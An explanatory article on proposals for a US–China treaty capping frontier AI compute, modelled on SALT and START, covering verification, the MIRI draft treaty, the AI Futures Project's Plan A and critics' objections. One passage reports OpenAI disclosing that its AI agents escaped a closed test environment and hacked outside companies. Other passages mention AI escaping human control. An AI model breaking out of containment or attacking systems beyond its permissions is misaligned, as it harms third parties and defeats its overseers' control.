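# Proposals for a US–China treaty limiting frontier AI, modelled on SALT and START

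## What SALT and START did, and how they became a model for AI

Since 2023, researchers and policy institutes have proposed that the United States and China sign a treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The treaty would set limits, most often on the computing power used to build such models, and let each country check the other's compliance. No such treaty exists. Supporters point to the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped their long-range nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first of these in 1972. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991 and New START in 2010.

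### From launchers to warheads

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *SALT I Interim Agreement* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both countries from starting to build additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. The text gives no total for these launchers, but the freeze held the United States at 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A protocol limited the United States to 710 submarine missile launchers and the Soviet Union to 950, and either side could reach its limit only by retiring older launchers.

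The ceilings were unequal, and the two delegations never agreed on why. Soviet negotiators argued that their higher submarine ceiling only partly made up for the submarines of America's NATO allies and for American submarine bases abroad. The American delegation rejected that reasoning, but both sides signed the agreement.

Under SALT I, each side verified the other's compliance through "national technical means", its own instruments for watching from outside, chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them. There were no inspectors because the Soviets had refused them for fear of espionage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

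Satellites could check limits on launchers because they can photograph missile silos. They cannot count the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I did not cap them. The agreement also permitted modernisation, so either side could fit more warheads to the same number of launchers. It had other gaps when it was signed. The delegations had failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy", and the Americans had dropped their demand for an explicit ban on mobile land-based launchers to close the deal.

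START I capped the warheads too. The *START I Treaty* gave each side seven years from entry into force to get down to no more than 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. The interim warhead limits were 9,150 after three years and 7,950 after five. The warhead count depended partly on counting rules. Every deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type, even if it carried fewer. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry twenty missiles.

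Satellites alone could not check limits like these. START I therefore required the two sides to exchange data on their forces and report changes. It also required them to broadcast measurements from missile test flights, mostly without encryption, and to admit inspectors. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, inspectors gave 16 hours' notice of their arrival for most kinds of inspection. When they came to count the warheads on a missile, they did not name the base until four to 24 hours after landing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts START I's annual quota at 28 short-notice inspections.

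The *New START Treaty* lowered the ceilings to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. It also simplified the counting rules, so that each missile counted as the number of warheads it carried and each bomber as one. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at other sites such as storage and conversion facilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the drop from 28 under START I was smaller than it looks, since inspectors could do in one base visit what had previously taken two.

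New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, and the two governments extended it for the full five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year if Washington did the same, but the two sides had not reached a formal agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. The nuclear ceilings and inspection rights that serve as the model for AI have therefore lapsed.

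### What a limitation treaty is

SALT and START were limitation treaties, one of several types of arms control. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) separates the types by what they restrict. A non-proliferation treaty tries to keep countries from acquiring the technology behind a weapon. A ban, such as the one on anti-personnel land mines, forbids making or stockpiling the weapon but still allows access to the underlying technology. A limitation treaty lets the parties build the weapon but limits how many they may have. Other agreements restrict only how armed forces use a weapon in war.

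An AI limitation treaty would let both countries have frontier AI up to a ceiling. A treaty against building superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would be a ban, and an agreement to keep dangerous models away from third countries would be non-proliferation.

Lamberth and Scharre, writing about military AI, find that simple, total bans have usually held up better than complicated rules. SALT and START were complicated but still worked. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and restricting peacetime production rather than conduct in war. A US–China treaty would share both features. But they also find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and neither government sees frontier AI that way.

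### Why chips became the thing to count

A ceiling needs a unit. For AI the proposed units come from compute, the computing power that training and running AI consume. A training run is the process of producing a model by adjusting it on data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform along the way. To estimate it, one multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the running time. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

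10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A *training cap* would limit that total for any one run. A *compute-stock cap* would limit all the AI chips a country may hold or operate, which is closer to counting launchers. Chips differ in speed, so a stock cap needs a conversion rule, just as START I needed one for bombers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100.

Counting the models themselves would be much harder, because a trained model is a file and anyone who has it can copy it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable method exists for detecting in advance the harm an AI system might do.

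Advanced chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a frontier training run uses thousands of them in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of those on the world market, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the leading designs, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the chips' circuits.

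But the comparison with missiles has limits. A missile launcher has one purpose, while the same chip can train a frontier model or serve a company's customers. A chip also doesn't have to be in the country that uses it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A count of the chips in China would miss the chips in those centres. The supply chain may not stay narrow, either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was building up its own industry, which he described as "many years behind".

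Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Baker notes that a compute threshold would ideally be updated as efficiency improves, so that it continues to cover high-risk development. SALT I had a similar weakness because it fixed the number of launchers while the missiles in them improved.

### Two early arguments

Baker's April 2023 paper was an early attempt to work out in detail what nuclear verification implies for AI. It covers how to verify compliance with rules and does not propose a ceiling. One of its examples is a rule that an independent safety auditor must approve certain high-risk training runs in advance. The paper does not address whether a treaty would be desirable or whether negotiations would succeed.

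Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training could be reduced to a level that states have managed in nuclear agreements. A government might hesitate to reveal where its data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A rough calculation puts the cost of direct inspections at or below what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. These comparisons depend on chip-checking methods that protect the user's data and software at an acceptable price, which still needed research when Baker wrote.

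The nuclear record is good but limited. Neither side is widely thought to have attempted the gravest violation, keeping strategic arms far above the limits, so Baker judges that the verification systems are untested against it. Across START I, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, there was one allegation of serious secret cheating, in which the United States alleged that Russia had developed and tested a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. The IAEA's record includes worse failures. Its older safeguards covered declared nuclear sites and missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Verification of an AI treaty could similarly miss an undeclared data centre.

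Baker also recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could extend quickly if the political will appeared, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Fifteen years passed between SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification, and the 1987 treaty, the first of these US–Soviet agreements to send inspectors to missile sites.

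Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser during SALT I, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They called the United States and China the only two AI superpowers and urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI arms control face to face. But they thought AI differed from nuclear weapons at least as much as it resembled them. Private companies lead its development, and it is digital, whereas missiles and warheads were physical and "thus countable". Another difference, and one of their main concerns, was that AI advances too fast for Cold War-style negotiations.

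Kissinger and Allison recommended a summit, an advisory group with scientists from both countries and, later, an international agency comparable to the IAEA. They did not ask for a cap on training or chips. They compared Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause to nuclear-era schemes that had failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Chip-counting proposals can be read as a reply to their point about countability, since they limit hardware instead of software, but they don't address the point about speed.

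The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised another difficulty in response to the essay: the United States would be asking China to help contain dangerous AI while using export controls, in force since October 2022, to hold back China's own AI.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on talks, a channel for reporting incidents, and principles for military use of AI. None of these agreements limits AI training or the number of chips.

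Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, a month after the *Foreign Affairs* essay, and agreed to open government talks on AI. Officials from both countries held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. At their next, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits. It was unclear which incidents would be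 serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, and described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Sharing these methods would help any later agreement that depended on measuring what a model can do, but it would not oblige either country to hold a model back.

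Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne. In Lamberth and Scharre's terms, this is a rule on use. It extends the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons but doesn't limit the size of the AI either country can build. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Issues left over from Shenzhen include tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

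## What supporters want the two countries to sign

Supporters of a treaty argue that the United States and China face the same danger from AI and that neither can remove it alone. An AI system that its developers could no longer control would threaten every country, whichever one had built it. But a country that stopped development on its own would soon lose its lead to the other. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want Washington and Beijing to stop together and then bring in other states, with benefits for those that join and sanctions for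 those that refuse.

Their main fear is a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, far above the risks that governments tolerate from nuclear power. They add that a government that does not fear extinction might still want a halt, because it would also slow mass unemployment, misuse by terrorists and the erosion of nuclear deterrence.

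Some people inside the AI companies support part of this argument. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of several leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324.

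The letter describes the same problem, that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they disagree about what should follow. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is good evidence that people who build frontier AI want the option of a joint slowdown, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular treaty.

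### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty of 15 articles, with a commentary on each. MIRI is a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Article I bans the parties from building it, and the numerical limits in later articles are meant to enforce that ban.

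An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. Each country could therefore block a relaxation of the limits. Each could also block a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site on its own territory, because these inspections would need the council's consent.

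In a deadlock, Article XII of the draft would let any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "protective actions" as a last resort, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The council would review these actions afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to treat them as provocations. START had no such provision. In a treaty between the US and China, each nuclear power would be agreeing in advance that the other might attack its data centres.

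The training cap is 10^24 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the computation in the 90-day run on 10,000 chips worked out earlier, and less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The authors chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same computation. They cite START I, which required each side to give up more than 4,000 warheads, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

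A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the training code for review and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, whereas START let each side build missiles within the treaty's ceiling without the other's permission.

The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft can't recall those models, so this limit is meant to restrict how much people can improve them.

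Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The parties would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, whereas START I gave the two sides seven years to make their cuts. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI services.

### What 16 chips can do

The figure of 16 comes from the earlier formula for the size of a training run, rearranged to give the time:

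time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at low numerical precision. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second and need 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach 10^22 FLOP.

| Limit | What the draft forbids | Time on 16 chips |
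|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A larger training run without approval and monitoring | about 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | More post-training than this | about 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any larger training run | about 2 years |

The authors cite the first and last of these times to justify the 16-chip line. Someone with unmonitored chips could easily reach the monitoring threshold, but two years is too long to be practical for most forbidden training. The post-training limit is less secure because, by the same formula, the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could download a powerful model and exceed it in about ten weeks.

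A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. The draft therefore requires continuous checks on how declared chips are used, and the operator would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep that level out of reach, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at the average rate.

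Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading a training run over many small sites, on better AI chips and on better ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Its drafters think the restrictions are enforceable partly because the field is small, with about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies. They cite as precedent the 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons information secret by default.

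Limits on research into training methods would have no counterpart in SALT or START, because even a better missile still needed a launcher that satellites could count. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a cheater has to hide, so a treaty that did not limit this research would become harder to verify each year.

The authors concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the American lead in AI, and that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets and that the powers to track chips and researchers could serve an authoritarian government, though they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

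Scher and colleagues also based the draft on their judgement that AI models in August 2025 could do little to help build superintelligence, so controlling the training of new models was enough. They warn that if a model could automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control what people do with finished models, which is more difficult and more intrusive. Less than a year later, "Pacing the Frontier" said that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the draft's cap on training would no longer be enough by Scher and colleagues' reasoning.

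### Adoption in stages

An appendix to the draft describes a hypothetical sequence of six stages. In the first, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, officials set up secure channels, tell each other the locations and sizes of their data centres, and give notice of major training runs. The third stage consists of negotiations on binding limits and trials of the verification methods, and the fourth is the full agreement. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

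The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the communication channels in the second stage. The data exchange in that stage would be a much larger step, and is the part most like START I, whose classified annex gave the coordinates of each side's strategic weapons.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a different proposal, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". The forecasting group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The proposal calls for the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

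*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* proposes that each country first declare publicly what computing infrastructure it has, and that all training of new models stop while negotiators work out permanent rules. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, gives the authors' estimate that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The new and traced chips would all go to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country could inspect.

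Training would then resume under a ceiling on model capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at models about as capable as the most gifted humans and use these for several years to work out how to make superintelligence safe, before restarting in 2040.

Plan A and the MIRI draft differ most on research. The MIRI draft would restrict it, while Plan A would have companies publish their training methods so that each government could see what the other's developers were doing and object to it. The trained models would stay secret. Publication would also help anyone running a hidden project, which is one reason the plan would slow work on new methods and rely on more chips for much of AI progress.

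The two proposals also draw different conclusions from the history of arms control. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades. Plan A expects any treaty to fail eventually, noting that the START treaties lasted about thirty years. It argues that even a well-run full pause could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race might then resume in worse conditions. It would therefore use the time a treaty lasts to make progress under supervision. Plan A accepts that a full pause would be better if the deal were stable and more capable models did little to help with safety.

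Supporters would guard against the treaty's collapse by putting each country's new data centres where the other could easily attack them. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the treaty ended, American forces would move to seize the Chinese chips in Canada, but China would destroy the chips first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia, so both countries would lose the computing power they had added under the treaty. Under START, by contrast, each side kept control of its remaining weapons.

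Plan A resembles START in its declarations and mutual inspections, but START I wrote its ceilings into the text, while Plan A's ceiling rises by increments that the two governments negotiate as they go. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains how to make computing visible but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. In reply, one of the plan's authors defended case-by-case bargaining as better than the present situation and invited proposals for something firmer. The objection is serious for a treaty modelled on START, because START's inspectors had fixed limits to check against.

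The plan also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while China acts as it would in real life. Its authors argue that China would sign because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. They expect the leading American AI companies to oppose the deal. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared less than three weeks after the plan with support from some of those companies' leaders, but it did not call for anyone to publish training methods or move chips abroad.

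### A ceiling on each country's chips

The MIRI draft does not cap each country's stock of compute, which would be the closest equivalent of START's ceilings. A country could own any number of chips if it declared them and trained nothing above the limit. The nearest provision, in Article VI, lets the Executive Council limit annual AI chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. Plan A calls for building more data centres during the slowdown.

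Both proposals share a weakness. If the treaty failed, each country would still have its chips and could use them for training at once, unless Plan A's scheme for destroying them worked. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this spare capacity "dry tinder". A smaller stock of chips would slow such training. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about four months on 100,000 chips at an effective 10^15 operations per second each, and more than three years on 10,000.

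Plan A's team is open to limiting computing power instead of research, which it thinks would be easier to enforce. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that tight limits on chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips and factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

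### Relaxing the limit, or leaving

Most supporters see a limit as temporary, so a treaty has to specify how the limit ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit clauses of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. The clauses dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave early, and none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

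START I ran for 15 years and could be extended by five more. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START kept that wording and cut the notice to three months. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many governments still do not recognise that withdrawal.

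For AI, Finke assumes a cap on training like MIRI's, which the parties would raise in steps as the danger receded. It would be hard to tell when that had happened. Two governments may sign for different reasons, one fearing rogue AI and the other unemployment, and then disagree about whether the danger has passed. A panel of experts could decide, but governments might not accept its judgement. A period without accidents would prove little, because it would be evidence only about the models the treaty allowed.

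Finke recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted the conditions by the end, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The MIRI draft has no end date, and MIRI would lift the restrictions only after researchers had years of success in making AI safe. The default matters because either country could refuse to agree to a change, which would keep the limits in place under MIRI's draft but could end them after five years under Finke's proposal.

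A party could also leave early, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a case in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, the treaty might still bind its members when the outsider was ready to train. If no outside country could get that close, Finke would leave out the right of withdrawal.

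MIRI's draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand over its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Finke's recommendation has a four-month notice period and no such requirement, so a country could spend those months preparing its data centres and start training above the old limit on the day the notice expired.

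## The case against a binding limit

The most serious objections to a treaty apply even if AI is dangerous. Critics argue that inspectors could not count frontier AI the way they counted missiles, and that a ceiling would bind the United States more tightly than China. Several of these critics still want the two governments to talk.

### Counting and cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make both arguments in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. In their view, the countries are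 competing over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which is suited to inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, from ideas generated in a conversation with one of them.

A cap on AI training would hold back medicine, software and everything else that better models might improve, whereas the missiles that START removed had no civilian use. The difficulty of telling harmful uses of AI from legitimate ones is a weaker objection, because a cap would limit every large training run whatever its purpose.

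In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, disagree with Dodge and Hochberg about counting chips. Choussat and Khoja propose that the few leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Auditors would compare the total in those records with the number of chips in declared data centres, and check the result against satellite images and electricity consumption.

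Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on keeping track of chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, cloud access to those chips, and the tools to make them. They also show how badly such controls now work. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks like these would also make a treaty's count of chips inaccurate. A treaty would add declarations and inspectors inside China, but it would need a more complete count than export controls do. Export controls still slow China down if they miss some chips, while a treaty could fail if the missing chips were enough for one forbidden training run.

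Dodge and Hochberg also argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind in models and hardware, it would also gain from slowing the United States while trying to speed up its own progress. They infer this intention from China's conduct under trade agreements and from earlier cheating by Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and by the Soviet Union.

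The Soviet record partly supports the critics. In the early 1980s Moscow began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and it admitted the violation only in 1989. But American satellites had found the radar while it was still under construction. The record on the ceilings is better, since Baker's review of three nuclear treaties found only one allegation of serious secret cheating. In the German case, as Dodge and Hochberg write, the other signatories knew about the violations but lacked the will to act, so better inspection would not have helped them.

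Beijing could probably enforce a limit on its own companies. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. Its willingness to enforce a limit would depend on what it expected to gain from the treaty.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China* before the Beijing summit in May 2026. The paper warns of two ways an agreement can hurt a country that honours it. Another party may leave and build freely, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. Or it may stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 by secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

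The naval history is less damning than R Street suggests. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, so the treaty's limits applied until the end of 1936. Japan started building its giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, after the limits had expired. The limits were also not the main restraint on the US Navy, which had not built all the ships the naval treaties allowed. Congress authorised building up to those limits in March 1934, before Japan gave notice.

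R Street is right that years of planning around a treaty affect what a country builds. The United States designed its first new battleships to fit the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, while Japan's *Yamato* was nearly twice as heavy. But *Yamato* took about four years to build, so other navies had time to respond. An AI treaty might not allow that much time. If it capped training but left the chips in place, a country could complete a forbidden training run within months of withdrawing.

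The Biological Weapons Convention began without inspections and still has no standing system for them. Its failure is a strong argument against signing an unverified ban, but a weaker one against the AI treaties that supporters propose, all of which include inspection. R Street argues that inspection can't work because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. It points out that a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training, is a poor guide to its abilities. The proposals avoid that problem by counting chips and training computation, although these also become poorer guides as training methods improve.

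### Who would give up more

Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty largely because of its ratio. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, while Japan could keep only 315,000. Japan later demanded equality and walked out of the talks when the others refused. SALT I set higher limits for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Congress approved it but, in an amendment sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson, asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. START I and New START set equal ceilings, which was easier because the two arsenals were by then of similar size.

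The United States has far more AI chips than China. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a dataset of large AI clusters, and in May 2025 about three-quarters of the computing power in it was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and it counted chips by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented abroad did not count as Chinese.

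If the US compute stock were five times China's, capping both at China's level would make the United States give up four-fifths of its chips and China none. Halving both stocks would preserve the American advantage, but China would have to accept the kind of permanent inferiority that Japan rejected. An equal training cap is easier to negotiate because it doesn't touch the stocks. It would remove the American advantage in training new models and leave the United States with more chips for running existing ones.

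China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chipmaking. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks and excludes unreleased models. Scher and colleagues' figure of about six months is instead the time the nearest Chinese company might need to catch up if the United States paused alone. Bessent was giving his opinion of chipmaking when he said China was "many years behind".

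A small lead can be very valuable if it lasts. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement much weaker than a cap, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance to avoid surprising the other. He argues that both countries might want such warning if neither expected a temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that did expect a monopoly would have no incentive to join, because the warning would weaken its advantage. A binding cap would restrict that leader more, so the argument applies even more strongly to a cap. Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. An AI race that one side might win permanently may offer no such basis for agreement.

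Countries do sometimes give up a potential military lead. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up a building programme that could have produced the strongest battle fleet in the world, partly because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. That budget pressure is weaker in AI, where private companies and their investors pay for most of the data centres.

Choussat and Khoja reply that the leader's advantage is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the gravest dangers are symmetric, since an AI system that caused mass unemployment, helped terrorists or escaped human control would harm both countries, whoever had built it. Second, the leader could not keep its methods secret for long, so racing ahead would also speed up its rival's progress. Employees carry ideas between companies, foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can get in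 through software or tampered hardware.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that a race gives the leader a lasting advantage worth *G* with probability *p*, and ends in a catastrophe costing *L* with probability *q*. Count a treaty that prevents both outcomes as zero. The leader then does better by racing when

*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

If a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as a lasting advantage would do good, and its probability is 10 per cent, racing is never worthwhile. If its probability is 1 per cent, racing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lasting advantage is above 10 per cent. Choussat and Khoja in effect argue that the chance of a lasting advantage is substantial and the probability of catastrophe is low. A government that doubts the danger, or believes it can keep its lead, could accept this way of comparing risk and benefit and still refuse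 to sign. Doubts about whether the treaty would work also weaken the case for signing, because a treaty that fails does not prevent the catastrophe.

The point about leaks is the weaker half of their reply. Even if both countries knew the same methods, the one with more chips could still train larger models and run more copies of them, so stealing methods would not by itself end the American lead.

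The argument that AI endangers both countries is harder to dismiss. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The party probably thinks it has its own companies under control, and so has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing could want a limit for its own protection, without planning to cheat on it.

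### What the two governments say

The Trump administration argues that the United States must stay ahead of China on AI. At a public event on 8 September 2026, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). Around the same time, he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away from the United States on AI, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). About a week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing shared risks with China.

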